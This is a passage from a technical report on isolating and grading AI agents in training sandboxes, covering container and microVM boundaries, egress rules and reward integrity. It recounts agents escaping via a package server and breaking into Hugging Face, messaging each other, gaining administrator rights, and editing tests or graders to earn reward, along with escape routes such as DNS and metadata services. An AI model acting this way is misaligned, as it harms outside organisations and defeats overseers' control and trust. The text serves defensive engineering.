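| Incoming traffic | Nearly every request needs a secret token, and only approved machines can connect | Any misuse before these controls existed, since there are no logs of past requests |
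| Cloud metadata service, which gives a machine information about itself | The rules for outgoing traffic block access | Sandboxes without these rules |

The entries for execution explain why Yan and colleagues do not claim to protect against a malicious co-tenant, meaning a hostile program on the same machine. Sandman's containers have the namespaces, resource limits and reduced capabilities described earlier, but not the system-call filter or the user mapping. A kernel flaw would therefore be easier to reach from them than from a default Docker container.

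One argument for accepting the weaker isolation of containers is that a single company may own the model, the tasks and the neighbouring sandboxes in a training cluster. A public cloud provider needs stronger boundaries because it has to assume that one customer will attack another. Containers also run existing task images without changes, need no special hardware and allow more rollouts on the same machines. If microVMs allowed only a quarter as many rollouts, the operator would have to buy more machines or train more slowly to guard against attacks that might not happen.

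The case against is that all the containers depend on one kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* states that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Even without an attacker, sharing increases the cost of accidents. Suppose a sandbox has a probability $p$ of crashing its kernel, an operator runs $N$ sandboxes a day, and $k$ of them share each kernel at any one time. The expected number of rollouts lost each day is approximately

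$$L = N \times p \times k.$$

If one in a million of DSec's 3 million daily sandboxes crashed its kernel, three kernels would crash each day. If every sandbox had its own kernel, three rollouts would be lost. If 3,200 containers shared each kernel, 9,600 would be lost, or about 0.3% of the day's total. A training system can repeat lost rollouts, so crashes mainly waste compute. An escape could be much worse, because a program that controls the kernel can alter the files of neighbouring sandboxes and therefore their rewards.

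Running groups of containers inside virtual machines is a compromise, which DSec uses for all its containers. The containers in each group share the kernel of their virtual machine, and the agent's system calls go to that kernel. The containers stay fast and dense, but a crash or escape has to get through a second boundary before it reaches the physical machine. In the example above, dividing the 3,200 containers among eight virtual machines would reduce the loss from 9,600 rollouts to 1,200.

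Running containers inside a virtual machine protects the host better than it protects neighbouring containers in the same machine, because they still share a kernel. Sandman's containers also appear to run inside virtual machines, since Yan and colleagues mention that microVMs would need nested virtualization. But containers from the company's other workloads share those machines, so the virtual machine boundary does not protect them from the agent's code. Huang and colleagues keep different users' sandboxes apart on DSec, which limits the spread of kernel faults but lowers sandbox density.

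Operators can also choose a boundary for each task, as DSec's users do, but this relies on predicting where the dangerous commands will run. In the DSec accident with the misdirected attack, the stronger boundary around the target made no difference because the agent was isolated only by a container.

Containers inside virtual machines seem reasonable for ordinary repair tasks, as long as the operator can accept losing the sandboxes that share a virtual machine. Tasks that contain hostile code or require the agent to attack software justify a microVM for the agent as well as for its target. Neither choice determines what a sandbox may send over the network. Reflection enforces its network rules separately, and they work the same way whether a sandbox uses gVisor or a microVM.

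## Network access and effects outside the sandbox

A virtual machine isolates a program from the host's kernel, but this doesn't stop the program from sending requests to web servers. Suppose the agent repairing the date parser runs in a microVM with internet access, finds a password in the repository and uses it to publish a new release of the parser. It can do this even if the microVM's isolation has no flaws. Deleting the microVM removes the agent's files and processes, but the release stays on PyPI and other people's computers go on installing it.

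To isolate a machine's effects as well as the machine itself, the operator has to control egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

Some outside effects are easier to repair than others. The owner of a website can delete an unwanted post, and a company can replace a leaked password, but nobody can recall a private file that strangers have already downloaded. Read-only requests can also do harm, since enough of them will overload a server. Any repair depends on people outside the training system, who first have to notice the damage.

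### Default-deny rules

Under default-deny egress, the system blocks all outgoing connections except those to destinations on an allowlist. If the system instead blocked only a list of forbidden destinations, the operator would have to anticipate every harmful server, including new ones that anyone can set up.

On DSec, the training program sets these rules for each task, by domain or by package mirror (a server that holds copies of packages). Huang and colleagues enforce them with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Each sandbox has its own eBPF programs, which compare its traffic with the allowlist by IP address (a machine's numerical address on the network), port (the number of a service on that machine) and protocol. The rules can change while the sandbox is running, so a task could have access to PyPI during setup and no access once the agent starts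 work.

Operators usually identify sites by names such as `pypi.org`, but a filter of this kind works on IP addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. Large hosting companies serve many websites from the same addresses, so a rule that admits one site may admit others. DNS lookups can also carry data out of the sandbox, because a request for an unfamiliar name may be forwarded to a server controlled by the name's owner. If an operator blocks ordinary connections but forwards every lookup, small amounts of data can still get out. It's safer to answer lookups only for names on the allowlist.

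On rented cloud machines, the provider's metadata service is reachable at a fixed local address and often issues temporary credentials for the cloud account. Rules that block only the public internet leave this service open. Yan and colleagues found that Sandman's sandboxes could obtain metadata service tokens unless Sandman's egress rules, called the outbound guard, were in place. The first two of their four training campaigns ran without the guard, which left roughly 290,000 of the 3.1 million sandboxes exposed. The researchers chose not to test whether the tokens could be used to get credentials. Other workloads that run without the guard are still exposed.

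Credentials matter because a network filter normally can't detect what a sandbox will do over a permitted connection. A sandbox that is allowed to contact a code-hosting site can read public projects without a password, but a password may also let it change private ones. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping their credentials out of the sandbox. Sandman's sandboxes, for instance, carry no Kubernetes account token. This doesn't protect other people's credentials, which are sometimes published by accident and can be found by an agent with web access.

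### Six labelled sandboxes that were still online

Sandman's outbound guard is stricter than an allowlist. It blocks all outgoing traffic except replies, which the training system needs to get the results of its commands. Short-lived setup containers install the rules before the agent starts, and the agent's container lacks permission to change them, even though its code runs as root. The guard also fails closed, so a fault should leave the sandbox disconnected. In Yan and colleagues' tests of single sandboxes, adding this guard and a similar one for incoming traffic raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

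Only a modified version of the software that creates sandboxes installed the guard. Sandman also attaches a label to each sandbox that should be cut off, but the label is only text in the sandbox's record and blocks nothing. While checking a set of tasks, Yan and colleagues tested six sandboxes that had the label but came from a version that did not install the guard, and all six reached the internet.

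The fault was narrow, as all 2,540 labelled sandboxes already running in the same part of the cluster had the guard. But an operator who relied on the labels would have counted the six as safe. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules. Before grading, a small program inside the sandbox also tests whether it can reach the outside and compares the result with the declared setting. This second check is more valuable because it would also catch failures nobody anticipated.

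### How a sandbox gains the reach of other services

A common compromise is to block the internet but allow access to an internal package mirror. When the mirror lacks a package, it often fetches the package from the public index. The sandbox can therefore still trigger internet requests through the mirror.

Let $A$ be the set of services on the allowlist, and let $F(x)$ be the set of destinations that service $x$ will contact on a client's behalf. The sandbox's real reach $R$ is the smallest set that satisfies

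$$R = A \cup \bigcup_{x \in R} F(x).$$

If the allowlist $A$ contains only the mirror, and the mirror fetches only from PyPI, then $R$ consists of the mirror and PyPI. If a flaw in the mirror lets clients choose which address the mirror fetches from, both $F(\text{mirror})$ and $R$ grow to include everything the mirror can reach, even though $A$ has not changed.

Agents can sometimes get code from outside the sandbox without exploiting a flaw. Huang and colleagues saw agents scan the network for reachable mirrors, looking for existing code that did what the task asked them to write. Some agents used a Go package proxy as intended to download code hosted on GitHub, and others installed newer releases of a package that might already contain the requested feature. A mirror restricted to the package versions that the tasks need would have given the agents much less to find.

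Two sandboxes can also communicate through a shared service if one can leave something there that the other can read, however strong the boundaries around them are. In 2026, agents at OpenAI did this through a package server running Artifactory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to leave messages, and that the server was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

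A shared cache can spread damage between sandboxes as well as pass messages. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes agents that replaced a trusted image in the server's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other sandbox ran the replacement. Requesting images by digest, a hash of their exact contents, protects against this because a substituted image has a different hash.

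Supporting services therefore need the same scrutiny as the sandbox. Each sandbox should have its own read-only credentials, and the service should contact only a fixed list of addresses. The services also have to stay available, because an outage can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the rewards. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues run several copies of each mirror behind one address.

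### Tasks that need packages or live services

Blocking all of a sandbox's network access removes most of these problems and has little effect on ordinary repair tasks. When Yan and colleagues denied outgoing traffic, the verdict changed for only 11 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified.

Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet is riskier when nobody has checked what the task needs. OpenAI describes a spreadsheet task from May 2026 that referred to files on Google Drive, although the sandbox had no internet access. The agent could not succeed without the files, but it kept going and tried to get around the network controls through the package server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it.

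The simplest way to provide packages is to install them while building the image, then disconnect the sandbox from the network. Every rollout then gets the same versions, and a PyPI outage doesn't affect the rollouts. DSec stores each task's repository and dependencies in one image layer. Agents build many of these environments by working in a sandbox and saving the result. Huang and colleagues give these agents separate accounts from the agents that later attempt the tasks.

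Packing has two drawbacks. Someone has to predict which packages the agent will need, which is difficult if choosing a library is part of the task. The sandbox still depends on the registry, the server that stores the images. In some of Amazon's earlier benchmark runs, sandboxes could not start because a base image had expired from the registry. A frozen mirror, which holds a fixed set of packages, gives the agent more choice without opening a route to the internet.

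Recorded responses are one substitute for live services, such as weather sites or payment systems, which packages can't replace. The operator sends a request to the real service once and stores the reply, and a small server returns that reply whenever a sandbox sends the same request. An agent can then submit the same payment repeatedly without moving any money. However, recordings cover only the requests that someone thought to make. A slightly different request gets an error or, worse, the reply to another request.

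Earlier versions of DSec recovered from an interruption by going through the log of an agent's commands and returning the stored result of each completed command. DSec did not run these commands again, so recovery did not repeat any side effects.

A stand-in service goes further than a recording by imitating how the real one behaves. For example, a stand-in mail server accepts messages, stores them and shows them in a recipient's inbox, but never delivers them to a real person. Since the server keeps its own state, the agent can send a message, read the answer and reply. The grader can inspect the stored messages, and the operator can delete everything afterwards. Copied websites for browser agents work the same way.

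Building the imitation takes work, and mistakes in it can teach the model bad habits. OpenAI describes a training task on a locally hosted social media site that required a post to show a particular update time, although the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gained administrator rights and changed the time by other means. Because the site was a stand-in, no real site was affected, but the training system still rewarded the model for breaking into the software around its task.

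Some tasks, such as open-ended research, need the web. An operator can route this traffic through a web cache, a server that fetches pages for the sandboxes under central rules. The rules have to distinguish reading from writing, and OpenAI's did not do so reliably. In May, agents used passwords that others had exposed online to create a repository on an outside platform through the company's web cache.

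On this evidence, the best default for coding tasks is to disconnect the sandbox from the network and include the dependencies in it. For tasks that involve messages, payments or accounts, the best default is to use stand-ins for the real services. Live access is hardest to justify during training, because the model attempts the same task many times and each attempt may affect the same outside system.

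### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents created that repository on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems while taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability.

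OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access and to get packages only through the internal server. The main dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and around the same time an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
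| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable. Staff discover that agents have taken control of it and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
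| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and announces the incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The decisive failure was in the package server. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that connection but allowed the agent to contact the package server, and it got out through there. A stronger virtual machine might have delayed the agent, but an agent in any sandbox with access to that server could have used the same route.

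Rebuilding the server on 6 July fixed one flaw but left another that nobody knew about, and it could not undo what the model had learned. The main model, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, had trained while agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet. Its agents soon found a new way to do both. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind this model and found that probing of infrastructure had become more frequent as training went on. The effects of a network failure during training can therefore persist after every sandbox and server involved has been replaced, because the model's weights retain the behaviour that the reward encouraged.

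OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

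The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. They base this on about 1,300 transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, which they say are often unreliable. The difference matters little for network control, because in either case an agent with a narrow technical task had a reason to enter another company's systems.

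At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 workers in its dataset-processing service, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a third organisation for storage and relayed traffic through a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

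OpenAI could rebuild its machines and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but neither could guarantee that no copies of the private data remained, because the agents had put some of it in public repositories.

Detection was slow despite several signals. The first steps to stop the evaluation came almost twelve days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and 22 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The June decision is perhaps easier to understand because the alert concerned network scanning, which looks fairly normal in a test of hacking ability. But such a test should be stopped sooner for the same reason, since staff can't easily distinguish an escape from the assigned work.

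After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and is adding two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. In the most severe cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

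### OpenAI's September training run

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* also mentions recent breaches by models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in AI development and gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his reasons.

OpenAI's next failure came on 20 September, in a training run that was also meant to have no internet access. An agent found a gap in the controls and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, asking in one for the capital of France.

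This time, according to The Straits Times, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand. In July, OpenAI had taken about five and a half hours after the final alert to begin stopping the evaluation. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds can make 720 attempts in two hours, and a training run may have thousands of agents.

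The known queries were harmless, but OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw. It also stopped training this model permanently. On 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that its models had accessed information on US government websites during training and evaluation. A few days earlier, it had disclosed that they had disrupted an Australian government website.

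The September run suggests that detection and shutdown need separate tests. An operator can rehearse a shutdown by triggering a false alert and measuring how long traffic continues to leave the sandboxes. Cutting the network first would also help, because it prevents new effects outside the sandboxes while staff decide whether to end the run. If the alarm was false, reconnecting a sandbox is also much easier than repairing someone else's system.

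## Keeping answers and graders out of the agent's reach

A rollout can earn a false reward without affecting the host, its neighbours or the internet. Reward integrity means the verdict depends on the work the task asked for. The opposite is reward hacking, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, defines as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task.

Isolation doesn't guarantee reward integrity because it only controls what crosses the sandbox's boundary. If the developers' fix for the date parser was left in a folder inside the sandbox, a microVM won't stop the agent from reading it. The same goes for the tests and any logs that contain expected results.

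*One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes the training of software-engineering agents, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In solution leakage, the agent finds the existing fix and copies it, so the code usually works. In verifier exploitation, the agent changes the tests or the software that runs them, so broken code passes. Both mislead training, because updates favour whatever behaviour led to a pass.

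These behaviours can be common. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework whose developers recorded six ways in which rewards went wrong, with rates from before they added defences:

| What went wrong | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works |
| The agent downloaded the reference fix | 1.9% | A firewall that the agent can't change |
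| The agent edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| The grader applied the reference patch itself | 2.5% of inspected tasks | Remove the affected tasks |
| The grader needed the network | Not measured | Store everything the grader needs in the image |
| The project was only partly built | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a reward of 0 |

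The first row probably overstates the cheating, since developers also read a project's history for legitimate reasons, such as to learn why a line exists. The last three rows involve no misconduct by the agent. A grader that applies the reference patch may pass every rollout, including one that changed nothing. This mostly wastes compute in training, but it raises every model's score in a benchmark.

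### Cleaning the image

Builders of a repair task normally apply the reference patch and check that the tests pass before using the task. This can leave compiled copies of the repaired code in the image, along with logs and test results. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found such material during training and evaluation. One copied an implementation from a build folder, and another recovered the missing code from a parallel source folder. The developers now delete both kinds of folder and any installed copies of the project.

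Xiaomi also clears caches outside the repository when training its models, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It keeps packages from other projects because the agent needs them to rebuild the software offline. Agents build many of the environments on DSec, and Huang and colleagues remove leftover data from the writable layer before saving that layer as an image.

Cleaning removes only the leaks that someone thought to look for, so Xiaomi's developers had a separate agent search the finished environments for leaks. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training, and it kept finding more after further rounds of cleaning. They stopped when it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is much better evidence than a checklist that no leaks remain, although a more capable model might still find one.

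Environments can also leak answers through the text they send to the agent, and deleting files from the image doesn't prevent this. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another report on reinforcement learning, describes 60 environments that returned some form of the reference solution to the model, most often in text such as feedback, error messages or extra data attached to a tool's result.

### Hiding the project's history

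Most coding tasks come from projects that use Git, a program that stores every recorded version of the code. If the task's builders copy the whole project, they may also copy versions from after the bug was fixed. *Avalon-M1* found such versions in SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two collections of training tasks. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished implementation was still on the project's main branch.

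Xiaomi's developers keep the repository's history up to the base commit and remove all later commits. This lets the agent investigate when a bug appeared, as a human developer would. Du and colleagues instead reduce the history to a single commit while the agent works, then restore the history if the grader needs it.

Keeping the earlier history is reasonable when the project had the bug at the base commit, but if the task's builders inserted the bug into working code, the older version contains the answer. *Avalon-M1* found this problem in SWE-smith, another task collection, which added its bugs as changes on top of the recorded version. Tasks with inserted bugs therefore need a new starting commit that includes the bug.

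Cleaning the local history doesn't remove public copies of it. *Avalon-M1* reports that agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 audited sessions on OpenSWE tasks with cleaned histories. Blocking these downloads requires network rules, such as the allowlists described above. Du and colleagues run their firewall in a separate container with its own privileges and change the rules between phases of the task. Neither cleaning nor a firewall helps if the model saw the fix in its original training data, which often includes public code.

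### Extracting the patch and restoring the tests

Once the agent stops, the grading system must select which of its changes to grade. Extracting only a patch discards the agent's other side effects, but the patch can still contain harmful changes. One of Amazon's agents used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so Yan and colleagues began leaving such files out of the patch after Sandman's four training campaigns.

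The step that collects the agent's changes also has to be trustworthy. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does not rely on the project's Git settings for this step, because the agent could have altered those settings to hide an edit.

Strict extraction can also discard honest work. If a task requires changes to test configuration files, a rule that excludes those files makes a correct solution fail. Patches can fail to apply for reasons unrelated to the agent. In a test of Sandman's current version, in 165 of 640 gradings the grader had to undo edits already in the task's image before it could apply the patch. Without that step, some correct patches might have received a reward of 0.

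After applying the patch, the grader restores the official tests, which cancels any edits the agent made to them. It's safer still to keep hidden tests out of the sandbox until the agent finishes, because an agent that can read the expected results can write code that produces only those results. *Avalon-M1* reports that in several environments, hidden tests were stored where the agent could find them. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes how a commercial coding agent was trained. For terminal tasks, the system adds the checking program only after the agent exits, then deletes it after grading.

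Official tests can still accept bad code, because many test suites are public and an agent could build the expected answers into its program. *Multi-step SWE* therefore also grades some tasks with modified tests whose answers the agent has never seen. Some of the test programs for an interpreter of the programming language Lua must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors can't pass.

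### Grading in a separate sandbox

Sandman starts a new grading sandbox for each test suite by default, because reusing one requires checking what the previous tests changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes grading patches in a separate environment.

However, the tests have to run the agent's untrusted code, so a flawed patch could interfere with the grader from inside the new sandbox. To prevent this, *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the software from source and runs it as a user who cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. It also stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward.

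*Avalon-M1* shows why the reward file matters with a test program that read its result from a file the agent could have created. *sudo L7* avoids this by taking the grade directly from the grader's output, and it checks the grader's hash to make sure nobody has replaced the program.

For terminal tasks whose results don't fit in a patch, the operator has to either run the grader in the agent's sandbox or copy more of the sandbox's state and accept more risk. *sudo L7* stops leftover processes before grading. Its grader also ignores instruction files in the workspace, because a language model grading the work could otherwise follow text the agent left for it.

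### Controlling who can send commands

Sandman puts a small server program in each sandbox to receive commands from the training system. Earlier versions of this program didn't check who had sent a command, which is why the unrelated container mentioned earlier could run commands in Sandman's sandboxes.

Yan and colleagues discovered the problem while testing sandboxes that blocked outgoing traffic but not incoming requests. An operator who tested only whether the agent could reach the internet would have missed this.

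Sandman now protects the program with the secret token and the filter on incoming traffic described earlier. Each sandbox has its own token, and the agent's container can't change the filter. An unrelated container could connect only if it had the sandbox's token and the filter failed.

These controls don't protect against a compromised training system, which has legitimate access to the sandboxes, or against an escape through the shared kernel. The four campaigns ran before these controls were in place, so nobody can rule out that someone tampered with their rewards.

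### Protecting the platform's own files

DSec has a similar program, chronus, in each sandbox to run commands and record their output. It has to be inside the sandbox to do this, so its logs and communication channels are there too.

Huang and colleagues found that agents searched these files and channels for leftover answers. Some tried to send messages to chronus that looked like user requests, and some tried to replace a program that chronus depends on. Others looked outside the sandbox, in package mirrors and newer software releases (see the previous section). Blocking incoming connections would not have stopped these agents because, unlike the unrelated container in Amazon's test, they were already inside the boundary.

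Ordinary file permissions offer little protection because many agents run as root. DSec therefore uses AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files and communication channels a program can use, even when the program runs as root. Its AppArmor rules limit agents' access to chronus's logs and channels. DSec's network rules limit where else agents can look for answers.

AppArmor enforces only the restrictions an operator has written. After DSec introduced these rules, an agent tried to get around them and corrupted the filesystem, as described earlier. Huang and colleagues say that the controls address only part of the problem and that they keep strengthening them as models change. Keeping answers out of the logs would be safer, because the logs would then need less protection.

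### When an agent installs a newer release

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a task to fix a bug in pytest, a popular program for testing Python code. Pytest failed to import certain files on Windows because it changed their paths to lower case. The agent installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code to check whether the bug had already been fixed.

The result depends on how the task is graded. If the agent leaves the new release installed and changes nothing in the project, a grader working in the same sandbox might test the new release and pass it. A separate grading sandbox would receive an empty patch, and the tests should fail. If the agent instead copies the relevant lines into the project, the patch will probably pass in either sandbox.

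This could reasonably count as a solution. Programmers often upgrade software to get rid of a bug, and the maintainer of an older version may copy a fix from a newer one. If a bug in pytest crashes someone's application, installing the new release may be the right repair.

*MiMo-V2.6* instead classifies the behaviour as solution leakage. The task was to repair pytest itself from the bug report and the assigned version of the code. The newer release contained the published fix, so copying it didn't show that the agent could find the cause of the bug. That ability matters most for bugs that no release has fixed yet.

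The task could also be badly specified. If its instructions said only "fix this bug" and the sandbox allowed access to every release of pytest, the agent had no clear reason to think a newer version was off limits. A reward of 0 would then punish it for breaking an unstated rule, and might discourage it from looking for upgrades in tasks where upgrading is the right fix.

When the goal is to train an agent to diagnose bugs, the pytest case is best described as leakage, but the task's designer is responsible for making the rule clear and enforcing it. Xiaomi's developers tell the agent not to retrieve existing solutions, and they block access to other versions of the package that may contain the fix. A task meant to test upgrading should state that goal and make the newer release available.

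### What a correct patch can't show

Even with a clear rule, the grader may be unable to tell whether the agent followed it. Du and colleagues define the reward for a rollout with $T$ turns as

$$r = V(s_{T+1})$$

where $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last turn and $V$ is the grader. Suppose one agent works out the pytest repair and another copies it, and both finish with identical files. The grader receives the same input both times, so a consistent grader must give both the same reward. Adding more tests doesn't help, because they would examine the same files.

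Finding out how an agent got its answer requires examining the rollout itself. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models did this after cleaning project histories and cutting network access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Rollouts in which agents tampered with the grading system passed 41% of the time.

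These figures suggest that the defences had stopped tampering from helping agents, but that retrieving answers still helped them. They don't prove it, since agents may be more likely to tamper when a task is already going badly.

The Qwen team then added a monitor that checks each rollout's commands, network requests and opened files for signs of a shortcut. During training, it reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

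| Share of rollouts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary benchmark score, in the last row, fell by almost 8 percentage points, while the share of apparently honest passes rose by 20. Anyone comparing the models by the ordinary score alone would have chosen the worse one. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The same kind of monitor was used both to train the model and to measure its behaviour, so the model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. To reduce this risk, the team regularly has another agent review rollouts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

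Xiaomi's developers change the reward before comparing the rollouts in a group. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, one honestly and one by copying. Both would get an advantage of +1.73 under the GRPO formula given earlier. Changing the copied rollout's reward to 0 lowers its advantage to −0.38 and raises the honest one's to +2.65. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training, although this figure excludes any the reviewing system missed.

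Reviewers can also mistake ordinary research for copying. A correct repair then gets a reward of 0, and the model learns to avoid useful research. Xiaomi's system therefore changes the reward only when there is evidence that the patch depended on an outside or leaked answer. This protects rollouts that did not copy, but an agent that copies without leaving clear evidence keeps its reward.

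## What makes a run repeatable, and how much conditions change the result

A correct patch can fail even if nobody has tampered with the tests. Suppose a date parser fills in the current year when a date has none, and one of its tests parses "29 February". The test passes in 2024 and 2028 but fails in 2025, 2026 and 2027, although the code is the same. A grader that runs the test in 2026 gives a correct patch a reward of 0.

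"Repeatable" can mean four different things, and an operator has to check each of them in a different way:

| What stays the same | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Compare the files, processes and settings of two new sandboxes |
| The response to the same actions | Run the same commands in both and compare the results |
| The verdict on the same patch | Grade one patch several times |
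| The average score | Run the same model on the whole set of tasks several times |

Comparing rollouts in a group requires that they start from the same state and that the same outcome always gets the same verdict. Comparing models on a benchmark also requires an average score that stays stable across repeated runs. An environment that responds the same way to the same actions is mostly useful for investigating failures, because a developer can replay a rollout to reproduce the failure.

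### One kind of repeatability without another

Sandboxes that start out identical can still behave differently. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents version 2.0 of a benchmark with 89 terminal tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests. Each task used a fixed image, so every attempt began with the same files. But the tasks had internet access, and *Terminal-Bench* later identified nine that relied on outside packages or services that had since changed.

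The verdict can also vary even when the responses are the same. An agent's commands might produce the same output in every rollout, but a slow test sometimes times out because the grading sandbox is running on a busy machine. Conversely, the date-parser patch should get the same verdict in two images with different text editors installed, even though they are different starting states.

Changing the memory limit can shift agents' average score without changing the verdict on a finished patch. When Yan and colleagues changed the limit in their grading sandboxes, no reference patch in SWE-bench Verified got a different verdict. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that scores rose by 1.54 percentage points when agents had up to five times the usual memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Testing a finished patch takes little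 memory, but an agent may use much more while it works.

An average can also hide unstable results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times under the same configuration. The model's overall score varied little, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

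Results from single runs vary even more in long computer-use tasks, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an expense-reimbursement task in which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

### What a random seed fixes

A program that needs random numbers usually calculates them from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, a test that picks 100 random dates picks the same 100 every time. This works only if the program draws its numbers in the same order and uses the same random-number algorithm. Everything else that affects the run remains free to vary:

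| Source of variation | Why the seed doesn't fix it | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The date comes from the machine | Give the program a chosen date |
| Time zone | It is a system setting | Set it explicitly |
| Hash order | Python uses a separate seed for it | Set that seed too |
| Thread timing | The kernel decides which thread runs next | Limit the number of threads or repair the test |
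| Dependency versions | Package indexes offer new releases | Install exact versions in the image |
| Network | Other people control the servers | Block the traffic or use recorded replies |
| Model sampling | It happens outside the sandbox | Set a seed there or turn off random sampling |
| Numerical variation | The order of calculations can change | Use slower software that keeps the order fixed |

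A Python program that prints a set of names may print them in a different order each time it runs, so a test that compares the text will sometimes fail. Python decides where to store each string in a set by calculating a number from it, called a hash, and for security reasons it changes these hashes each time it starts. It reads the seed for them from the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`, so seeding the ordinary random-number generator has no effect on them.

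Thread timing is harder to control. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. If a test starts a server in one thread and sends it a request from another, the result may depend on whether the server is ready in time. The kernel schedules threads differently depending on the load on the machine, and no setting in the image makes the schedule the same on every run.

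The model also adds variation. It normally chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes its output deterministic.

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that runs a language model processes several requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model writes. The agent then issues a different command, gets different output and continues from there.

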